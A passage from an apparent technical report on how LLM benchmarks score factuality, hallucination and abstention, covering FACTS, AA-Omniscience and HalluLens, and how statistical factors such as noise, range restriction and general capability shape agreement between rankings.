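If a model wins 350 of Arena-Hard's 500 comparisons (70%), the Bradley–Terry formula would put it 147 points above the baseline. That gap would match the one on Arena only if the judge had the same preferences as Arena's voters and the 500 prompts resembled theirs. The baseline also has to change as models improve, because once most models beat it nearly every time, their win rates are all close to 100% and no longer distinguish them.

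These tests were meant to approximate human preferences cheaply, and Arena's ranking became the usual standard for checking whether they did. In April 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, reported 89.1% agreement between Arena-Hard and Arena's English-language ranking. *Arena Hard*, a page on the benchmark-results site LLM Stats, still lists a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and human preference rankings.

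These early figures describe models that have long since dropped from the top of the leaderboard, and Arena has since changed its prompts, filters and sources of votes. Arena-Hard also has newer judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. High agreement with Arena did not show that the judges were checking facts or constraints. If Arena's voters preferred the long South Pole answer, a judge that also chose it would be scored as more accurate.

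## How factuality is scored

A grader checks whether an answer is true by comparing it with a stored correct answer, a document in the prompt, or evidence gathered separately for each claim. Evaluators also decide whether the model may look things up. These choices lead to four quite different tests, all called "factuality".

| Test | What the model gets | Who grades | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
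| Recall | A short question, with no documents or search | An LLM judge that has the correct answer | A wrong answer, and on some metrics an abstention |
| Search | A harder question and a search tool | An LLM judge that has the correct answer | A wrong answer, and on some metrics an abstention |
| Grounding | A document and a request about it | LLM judges that can read the document | Any claim the document doesn't support, even a true one |
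| Claim checking | A request for a long answer | Software that splits the answer into claims and looks for evidence | Each claim without support |

Recall tests measure parametric knowledge, which is what a model can produce from training alone. In December 2025, Google researchers combined recall, search and grounding tests in one suite, with a fourth part about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 15 models.

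### Recall and search in FACTS

The recall part has 2,104 short questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflected what many users wanted to know and kept those with an answer in Wikipedia, which most developers probably use for training. They then tried these questions on five models that anyone can download and dropped any that at least one model got right. Three human annotators checked each remaining question.

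This filter makes the test hard enough to separate strong models, but it also makes the scores a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use. For example, a score of 16% doesn't mean that a model gets 84% of users' everyday questions wrong.

The search part has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps to answer. One question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, which is 5821. Every model uses the same search engine, so differences in their scores can't come from the engine.

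In both parts, a Gemini model compares each answer with the stored one and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The recall grader can also mark an answer "unknown" when the grade is unclear. The main score is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so not attempting a question lowers the score as much as answering it wrongly. Cheng and colleagues found that, on recall, a panel of Google, OpenAI and xAI models ranked the tested models in the same order as Gemini alone. They don't report how often either grader agrees with people, though matching a short answer to a known one is fairly easy.

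Google built the test, and Google's models score highest on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the stored answers for the recall part, and the researchers discarded questions for which it found no support in Wikipedia, which could tilt the selection slightly toward Gemini's strengths. The search part is probably biased against Gemini, because the researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and that model came last.

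### Grounding, and the check for evasive answers

The grounding part uses 1,719 prompts from an earlier benchmark, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The answer passes if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. One of the judges' instructions gives the example of a text about red apples and yellow bananas. If the answer adds that bananas are cheaper than apples, that sentence is unsupported, even if it is true.

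An answer fails if even one of its claims is unsupported, so longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 40 claims passes only 45% of the time. The safest approach would be to say almost nothing. For example, a model asked to summarize why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document fully supports this reply, but the reply is useless because it doesn't explain why revenue fell.

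Jacovi and colleagues therefore added a second check, in which LLM judges decide whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request. An answer that doesn't is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate, even if every word has support. The factuality score thus partly measures instruction-following, but much more loosely than IFEval does, because the judges look for a real attempt at the request and don't check its constraints one at a time. For example, one prompt requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, but an answer with four bullet points per section could still be eligible.

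In the original version, an answer was ineligible only if all three judges rejected it. This eligibility check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash. The swap doesn't mean much, because the two were less than a point apart before and after, well within the margin of error. The judges weren't very good at judging eligibility. On 450 test answers, their macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts) were between 55 and 61 out of 100, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

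In FACTS Grounding, an unhelpful answer can't count as factual. Artificial Analysis does the reverse in a legal benchmark called Harvey LAB-AA, where work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every rubric item. This rule appears on the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which also lists its other tests.

### How far to trust the grounding judges

The 2025 suite uses two judges for grounding, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and averages their scores. Using models from more than one company matters because judges tend to score their own answers higher. Jacovi and colleagues measured an average advantage of 3.23% with the earlier judges.

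Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Gemini agreed with the humans 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. The humans had approved about 79% of the answers, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them more often than either model did, but it would never have caught an error. The researchers therefore chose judges by macro-F1, on which both models scored about 65.

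The judges' errors can be calculated from the published rates. Of the 68 answers that humans rejected, Gemini also rejected 33 and GPT-5 rejected 46. Of the 252 that humans approved, Gemini wrongly rejected 42 and GPT-5 wrongly rejected 69. If these error rates held for every model, one that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%. The best score in the suite, 74.2%, may therefore be closer to the maximum achievable score than it looks. However, the error rates probably vary with the model being judged, so they can't simply be used to correct the scores.

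### Changing places within one suite

The image part has about 1,500 questions. An answer has to include the essential facts from a human-written list, and it can't contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One answer about a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it got the color and position of the artist's signature wrong. The judge's macro-F1 against human ratings was 72.3 for checking coverage of the facts and 78.2 for detecting contradictions, better than for grounding.

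The FACTS score is the plain average of the four parts. These are the results for eight of the 15 models, in percent:

| Model | FACTS score | Grounding | Recall | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 25.7 |
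| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 41.5 |

Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between recall and grounding is only about 0.28. OpenAI's o3, for example, is fourth on recall and 14th on grounding, while GPT-5 mini is 14th on recall and seventh on grounding. The margins of error are about two points, so chance can't explain these differences in rank.

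A small model has less room to store facts, but it can still read a document carefully, and a search tool makes up for many of the facts it lacks. GPT-5 mini, for example, scores 67.9% with search, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low grounding score of o3 is harder to explain. OpenAI released o4-mini at the same time, and it scored even lower (29.3%), so the cause may be how OpenAI trained the two models.

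Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini is clearly the better choice for summarizing contracts, although o3 has the higher FACTS score. For trivia without a search tool, o3 is much better.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

FACTS Grounding gives one verdict per answer. Other tests count the claims in each answer, as the fact checker did in the South Pole example. They usually report precision, the share of an answer's claims that have support. Precision alone has the same weakness as grounding without the eligibility check, because a model can score well by saying very little. So evaluators often also measure recall, which compares the number of supported claims with the number a good answer should contain.

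*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used this approach, with a target of 32 claims, on requests such as describing a cyclone's effects on the island of Réunion. An answer with 16 supported claims has a recall of 50%, and anything above 32 counts as 100%. A combined score, F1@32, is high only if precision and recall are both high.

In their results, a model's rank can depend heavily on whether precision or recall is measured. Claude 3 Haiku came second of 13 models on precision, with 65.2%, and 12th on recall, with 59.0%. It made relatively few claims, but they were relatively accurate. GPT-4o led on both, with 71.0% precision and 84.9% recall.

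The target can even reverse the fact checker's verdict on the South Pole answers. The curt answer made two claims, both true, and the long answer made eight, of which six were true:

| | Precision | Recall (target of 32) | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt answer | 100% | 6% | 12% |
| Long answer | 75% | 19% | 30% |

Any fixed target reflects a judgment about how long an answer should be, and users disagree about that. A target of 32 would be too high for a question that asks for two sentences.

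### Three ways to score "I don't know"

If a test reports only accuracy, a model that is unsure of an answer should always guess, because an abstention can't count as correct. Such tests give developers a reason to train models to bluff. Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to score abstention separately.

The original version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The tested models get no tools, and their instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

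An LLM judge then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source is an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining answers, the metrics are:

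accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly, not by the total number of answers it gave.

One hypothetical model, A, answers every question and gets half of them right. Another, B, gets slightly fewer right but often responds that it doesn't know.

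| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong | 50% | 10% |
| Abstained | 0% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Net score | 0 | 35 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 18% |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but Model B does much better on the other two measures. Most people would probably prefer B as a source of facts, since A gives wrong answers five times as often and without warning.

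Whether OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5 ranks higher depends on how they are scored. On FACTS recall, o3 declined only 1.9% of questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so o3 finished slightly ahead on accuracy. Applying the AA-Omniscience formulas to the same results gives GPT-5 a net score of about 25 and a hallucination rate of roughly 70%, compared with about 16 and 96% for o3. GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 16%, largely because it declined 67.6% of the questions. Ranked by net score, it would rise from 14th to seventh.

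Each metric also rewards a different strategy. A model maximizes its accuracy by always guessing. It maximizes its net score by guessing only when it is more than 50% sure, because a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. It minimizes its hallucination rate by never answering, because a model that always abstains scores 0%.

Net score also has this problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth, because only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. Guessing would then raise a model's expected score whenever its answer had more than a one-third chance of being correct. Model A would score 25 and Model B 40, a much smaller gap.

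### AA-Omniscience results

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised the questions for version 1.1, which has 3,000. Artificial Analysis says it removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, fixed others that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and results from the two versions aren't comparable.

The table shows the leader on each metric at three points in time. The first row comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the others come from later versions of the company's results page.

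| | Highest accuracy | Highest net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (v1) | Grok 4 (39%) | Claude Opus 4.1 (4.8) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (26%) |
| September 2026 (v1) | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | GPT-6 Astra (44) | MiniCPM5-1B (1%) |
| Late 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon (4%) |

MiniCPM5-1B led Artificial Analysis' September results with a rate of 1%, which means that it almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. A model can achieve this by declining nearly every question, and MiniCPM5-1B is so small that its lead surely didn't come from broad knowledge. The Gemini 4 models, by contrast, are among the strongest available.

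Hallucination rates still vary widely among strong models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy and net score, but its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, compared with 4% for the Gemini 4 models. That estimate is based on Artificial Analysis' figures, which imply that the model failed to get 21% of all questions right, including about 12% that it answered wrongly. Rounding could shift the estimate by a few points. A model with 50% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate would still give more wrong answers, 15% of the total, because it would get fewer questions right.

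A model with high accuracy may still often guess instead of declining to answer when it doesn't know. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 86%, or about 37% of all the questions. Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate was 36%.

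A model's rank depends on the questions as well as the metric. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score when AA-Omniscience launched, but it was eighth of 15 on FACTS recall and would be ninth if FACTS were scored by net score. Gemini 3 Pro led FACTS, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that it also took first place on AA-Omniscience with a net score of 13, mainly because of its high accuracy.

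### Other things called a hallucination rate

Bang and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, but they divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. Model A's rate would be 50% under their definition instead of 100%. Model B's would still be 18%, but only because it abstains exactly as often as it answers correctly.

Bang and colleagues also treat abstention differently. Their short questions come from Wikipedia, so they assume the models saw the answers in training and count a refusal as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of these questions. The researchers also ask about things that don't exist, such as a made-up animal species, where refusing is the only right response. Mistral 7B answered 86% of the questions about invented things as if they were real.

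They also object to equating hallucination with factual error. In their view, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is wrong but hasn't hallucinated, because its answer is consistent with what it learned. AA-Omniscience would count that answer as a hallucination.

Developers also publish hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. Factuality rankings are specific to a test and a metric, so OpenAI's 2% for GPT-6 Astra can be compared with Artificial Analysis' 4% for Gemini 4 Argon only if both companies used the same questions and the same formula.

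## How agreement between rankings is measured and what distorts it

The rank correlation between two tests can change a lot with the choice of models, the number of models, or the precision of their scores, even when the tests stay the same. The recall and grounding rankings in FACTS, Google's factuality suite, have a rank correlation of only about 0.28, but this figure alone doesn't show that the two abilities have little to do with each other.

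### Spearman's and Kendall's correlations

A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can compare a percentage on one test with an Arena rating. Spearman's version, ρ, measures how far each model moves between two rankings. If there are n models and no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Unrelated rankings give 0 on average. The calculation below uses the scores that Cheng and colleagues published, but it is original to this report.

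| Model | Grounding rank | Recall rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 11 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 14 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 10 | 3 | 49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 7 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
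| Grok 4 Fast | 13 | 15 | 4 |
| o3 | 14 | 4 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 12 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 402, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 402)/(15 × 224), or about 0.28. Spearman's formula squares the differences, so large ones count heavily. OpenAI's o3 alone contributes a quarter of the total, and the correlation for the other 14 models would be 0.41.

Kendall's version, τ, is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The 15 FACTS models form 105 pairs. The two rankings agree on 62 and disagree on 43, so τ is 19/105, or 0.18. *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that τ is a rescaled version of the share of pairs on which two rankings agree. That share is (1 + τ)/2, or 59% here, so someone who used the recall ranking to guess which of two models is better at grounding would do not much better than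 by tossing a coin.

Kendall's τ is usually closer to zero than Spearman's ρ for the same data, so the two values aren't directly comparable. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) examined more than 50 benchmarks and found that the Pearson correlation between scores was also higher than τ, by about 0.2. Some researchers had used the same cutoff for "high" agreement with both Pearson and τ.

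### Old and new models together

Suppose two tests cover three generations of models, with four models in each. Both tests rank every new model above every older one, but within each generation they put the four models in exactly opposite orders:

| | Newest generation | Middle generation | Oldest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on test 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Rank on test 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 12, 11, 10, 9 |

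Spearman's correlation across all 12 models is 0.79, which most people would call strong agreement, but it is −1, a complete reversal of order, among the four newest models, which are the ones a buyer would consider.

Real benchmarks have this problem in a milder form. The research organization Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more highly with each other when they cover models with a wide range of release dates. One of its examples is METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI models can complete and has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench only includes models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

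The opposite effect, called range restriction, is a drop in correlation within a narrow group. Perlitz and colleagues tested for it by comparing random sets of models with sets of models ranked next to each other, such as third to seventh. Benchmarks agreed less on the adjacent models, especially in small sets. They also report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

The choice of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.50 between MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard. In a subset of 188 models, selected because more detailed scores were available, the correlation was −0.64.

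The correlation between two benchmarks therefore depends on which models are compared. A wide range of models is fine for testing whether progress on one benchmark usually comes with progress on the other, but a correlation that includes GPT-2 is close to useless for choosing among the current leading models.

### Noise in the scores

If a model's scores are partly luck, its ranks are too, and luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on the other. Random error therefore pulls correlations toward zero. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula for this effect, called attenuation:

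observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. If one test has a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, a true correlation of 0.80 between them will be measured as 0.59. This calculation is for correlations between scores, but noise affects rank correlations in much the same way.

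Noise lowers the measured correlation more when the models' true scores are close together. Suppose random error has a standard deviation of two points on both tests. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of ten points, reliability (the share of score variance that comes from true differences) is 100/104, or 0.96, and a true correlation of 0.80 shrinks only to 0.77. If the true scores of a group of leading models have a standard deviation of two points, reliability is 4/8, or 0.50, and the same correlation shrinks to 0.40. The top three models on IFBench have such similar scores that their order couldn't agree with another ranking much more often than chance.

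Researchers can estimate how repeatable a ranking is by splitting a benchmark. *BenchBrowser* (2026) draws two separate random samples of questions from the same benchmark, ranks the models on each, and calculates Kendall's τ between the two rankings. If τ between the two samples is only 0.7, a τ of 0.6 with a different benchmark is quite high.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the attenuation formula should recover the true correlation, but this works badly with small or noisy datasets. In a simulation of psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* found corrected values ranging from 0.38 to 1.72, although no real correlation can exceed 1.

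The formula also covers only random error. An LLM judge that favors long answers makes the same mistake every time, so the test still looks reliable. If two benchmarks use that judge, the shared mistake can make their rankings agree more than they should.

### Too few shared models

Benchmarks often have only a handful of models in common. For two unrelated rankings of n models, the standard error of Spearman's correlation is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.50 for five models, about 0.27 for 15 and 0.10 for 101. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) treats 15 models as enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. With five models, two unrelated rankings have a 22.5% chance of correlating at 0.5 or higher.

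The FACTS correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7, so recall and grounding could be unrelated or fairly closely related. The margins of error on the FACTS scores themselves are small enough to show that o3 is much better at recall than at grounding, but 15 models are too few to tell how closely the two are related in other models. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 15 models as independent, though they come from only four companies and six are from OpenAI.

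Perlitz and colleagues found that, in a small comparison, τ between Arena and MT-Bench could range from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models they included. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range, and reporting agreement separately for groups of closely ranked models.

### Holding general capability fixed

Even a precise correlation from many models doesn't show that two tests measure similar things. Larger models with more training tend to do better on almost everything, so two tests can agree only because both partly measure general capability. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement would remain among models of equal capability. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and r₁g and r₂g are their correlations with general capability, the formula is

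partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²)).

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose each test correlates 0.85 with general capability. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, between them. The partial correlation depends on whether the observed one is above or below that figure:

| Observed correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
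| 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | −0.44 |

An observed correlation of 0.73 almost vanishes once general capability is controlled for. Knowing that a model is good at one test would then add almost no information about the other beyond the fact that the model is generally strong. In the last row, equally capable models that did better on one test would tend to do worse on the other, even though the observed correlation is 0.60.

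General capability is hard to measure, which makes it hard to control for. Researchers often use an average of benchmark scores, but this can create a false trade-off between tests. If the average contains only the two tests being compared, any model that scores above it on one must score below it on the other, so the partial correlation is always −1. Controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the effect of capability, which leaves the correlation too high.

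The number of parameters avoids the circularity, but it is a rough measure and many developers keep it secret. Across the full leaderboard, every pair of benchmarks still had a positive correlation after Sha and Zhao adjusted for it. In the 188-model subset, though, the adjustment moved the correlation between IFEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from −0.15 to −0.48, which looks like a trade-off between following instructions and knowing things. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal between MATH and MuSR to the subset's different mix of model sizes. But adjusting for size lowered the full leaderboard's correlation between those two from 0.50 to 0.32 and moved the subset's only from −0.635 to −0.625, which they take as a sign that the selection of models or differences in training style also matter.

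### What factor analysis does

Twenty benchmarks form 190 pairs, too many correlations to interpret one at a time. Researchers can use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain them all. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who developed the rank correlation, pioneered the method to study human intelligence after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

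In the simplest version, each model has one hidden score, and each test has a loading, which is the test's correlation with that score. If the hidden score is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose a coding test and a mathematics test correlate at 0.72, coding and knowledge at 0.63, and mathematics and knowledge at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for knowledge reproduce all three correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the hidden score explains, which is 81% for coding and 49% for knowledge. The remaining variation is either specific to the test or noise.

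With more tests, a single factor rarely fits perfectly. The software can then add a second factor to account for the remaining agreement, then a third. Researchers name the factors afterwards by looking at which tests load heavily on each, so a label such as "reasoning" is an interpretation. Principal component analysis (PCA), a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Researchers usually report its results as a percentage, for example "the first component explains 70% of the variance".

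Either method can produce a large first factor just because the models vary widely in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the "capabilities" researchers extract this way are often little more than proxies for model size, and proposes a statistical model that accounts for size separately. Factors are computed from correlations and have the same problems, so a dataset that runs from GPT-2 to the latest models will almost certainly have a strong general factor.

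### Giving every model the same preparation

Rankings can also disagree because some models have been trained on the kind of task a test uses and others haven't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Unlike training on the actual test questions, it isn't cheating. For instance, a developer might include many multiple-choice questions in the training data, and the model would then do better on multiple-choice benchmarks than an equally capable model trained without them.

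In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) measured how much disagreement this causes. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks in areas such as language understanding, mathematics and medicine. They first tested every model as released. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and tested every copy on questions it hadn't seen. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) compares the usual method, testing models as released, to giving students an exam when only some happen to have covered the material.

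| | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average share of model pairs in the same order | 76% | 88% |
| Average τ between NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 70% | 86% |

After fine-tuning, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It had been surprisingly low even between tests of the same skill. The two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after. NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, went from an outlier to fairly typical. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar rise in agreement between the same two mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs only one training example.

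Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, to check whether the fine-tuning itself had made the models more alike. Among models without post-training, perplexity before fine-tuning was a good predictor of the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have revealed differences that already existed. The evidence is weaker for models already trained to follow instructions, where τ was 0.51.

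The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which would raise the correlations both before and after fine-tuning. The increase from 0.52 to 0.76 is more informative than either figure because both come from the same models and benchmarks. But the results may not hold for comparisons of today's leading models, which are much closer in ability. Many of those can't be tested this way because their developers don't easily allow fine-tuning.

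None of the 24 benchmarks measured people's preferences or checked constraints like IFEval's, but the study still gives good reason to suspect that some of the disagreement between instruction-following, preference and factuality rankings reflects what each developer chose to train its models for. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, tuning every model before testing would lead competing developers to a stable outcome in which the leaderboard ranks models by their underlying quality. But for someone who wants to use a chatbot as released, the ranking of the released models is the one that matters, including the effects of their developers' training choices.

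## How closely the three rankings agree in practice

Instruction-following and preference rankings agree closely across a wide range of models. How closely factuality rankings agree with either is less clear, because most studies that compare them measure factuality with a proxy such as exam questions. All three pairs of rankings agree much less among models of similar strength.

### Instruction following and preference

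In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ran several automatic benchmarks on 23 Arena-ranked models. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each benchmark's ranking and Arena's style-controlled ranking of April 18, 2025. They then averaged each benchmark's ranks with IFEval's to see whether the combined ranking matched Arena's more closely.

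| Benchmark | What produces the score | Correlation with Arena | Combined with IFEval (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | A program checks constraints | 0.919 | – |
| GPT-4o judging Arena-Hard prompts | An LLM judge compares answers | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Arena-Hard | An LLM judge compares answers | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval | The tested model acts as judge, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts are the key | 0.885 | 0.946 |
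| IFEval, strict | A program checks constraints | 0.880 | 0.911 |
| MixEval | Stored correct answers | 0.816 | 0.900 |
| AlpacaEval | An LLM judge compares answers | 0.761 | 0.891 |

IFEval's format checks predicted the votes about as well as Arena-Hard's LLM judge did. The order of the top few rows is unreliable because the 95% confidence interval for 0.919 runs from roughly 0.8 to 0.97. Loose grading may have predicted the votes better than strict grading because voters wouldn't mind the stray asterisks and opening lines that fail a strict check, but the gap is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

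The 23 models ranked from 10th to 119th on Arena, so they included none of the top nine and several models that few people would still have chosen. The next table, calculated for this report from the scores Liu and colleagues published, separates the ten models with the best Arena ranks from the other 13.

| Pair | All 23 models | Top ten | Other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval and Arena | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
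| MixEval and Arena | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| IFEval and MixEval | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The first column differs slightly from the published figures, probably because of rounding and tied ranks. Every correlation is much lower among the top ten models. With so few models, the standard error is about 0.33, so none of the three top-ten correlations is clearly different from zero. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest IFEval score of all 23 models but shared 37th place on Arena with GPT-4o mini, which scored eight points lower on IFEval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 18th on Arena and Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked 41st, although Gemini 1.5 Flash had the higher IFEval score.

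Newer models also show large disagreements, such as the opposite orders in which IFBench and Arena rank Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3.

### Why a format test predicts votes

General capability is part of the explanation, since a stronger model tends to write better answers and also keep track of a word limit, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The partial correlation between IFEval and Arena is still 0.71 after controlling for MixEval, a rough measure of capability. The partial correlation between MixEval and Arena after controlling for IFEval is only 0.33, which could be chance with 23 models. MixEval measures capability imperfectly, so 0.71 is probably too high, but IFEval appears to contain information about votes that MixEval lacks.

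That information may concern post-training. Liu and colleagues include three versions of two large open models, with almost no change in size between versions:

| Model | IFEval | MixEval | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 84.1 | 57.0 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.9 | 62.2 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.2 | 60.9 | 37 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 61.8 | 45.7 | 92 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 83.5 | 53.3 | 73 |
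| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.3 | 52.6 | 51 |

In both families, the last update raised the model's IFEval score and moved it up about 20 places in Arena's ranking, while its MixEval score fell slightly. More work on post-training probably makes a model follow instructions more reliably and also write answers people like. IFEval and Arena scores would then rise together even if Arena voters never checked whether answers met a prompt's constraints.

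Voters may also reward models directly for following instructions, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. Only about a fifth of Arena's prompts in mid-2025 had clear, specific requirements, and few of those resembled IFEval's.

The best evidence for a direct effect comes from programming, where users often care about how code is written. Zhong and colleagues compared their results for SWE-IF with model ratings based on more than 800,000 votes on coding prompts in Arena. They used two scores for each model: the share of the original problems it solved, and the share of answers that followed one added instruction about style or structure. They combined the scores as

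composite = α × instruction score + (1 − α) × correctness score,

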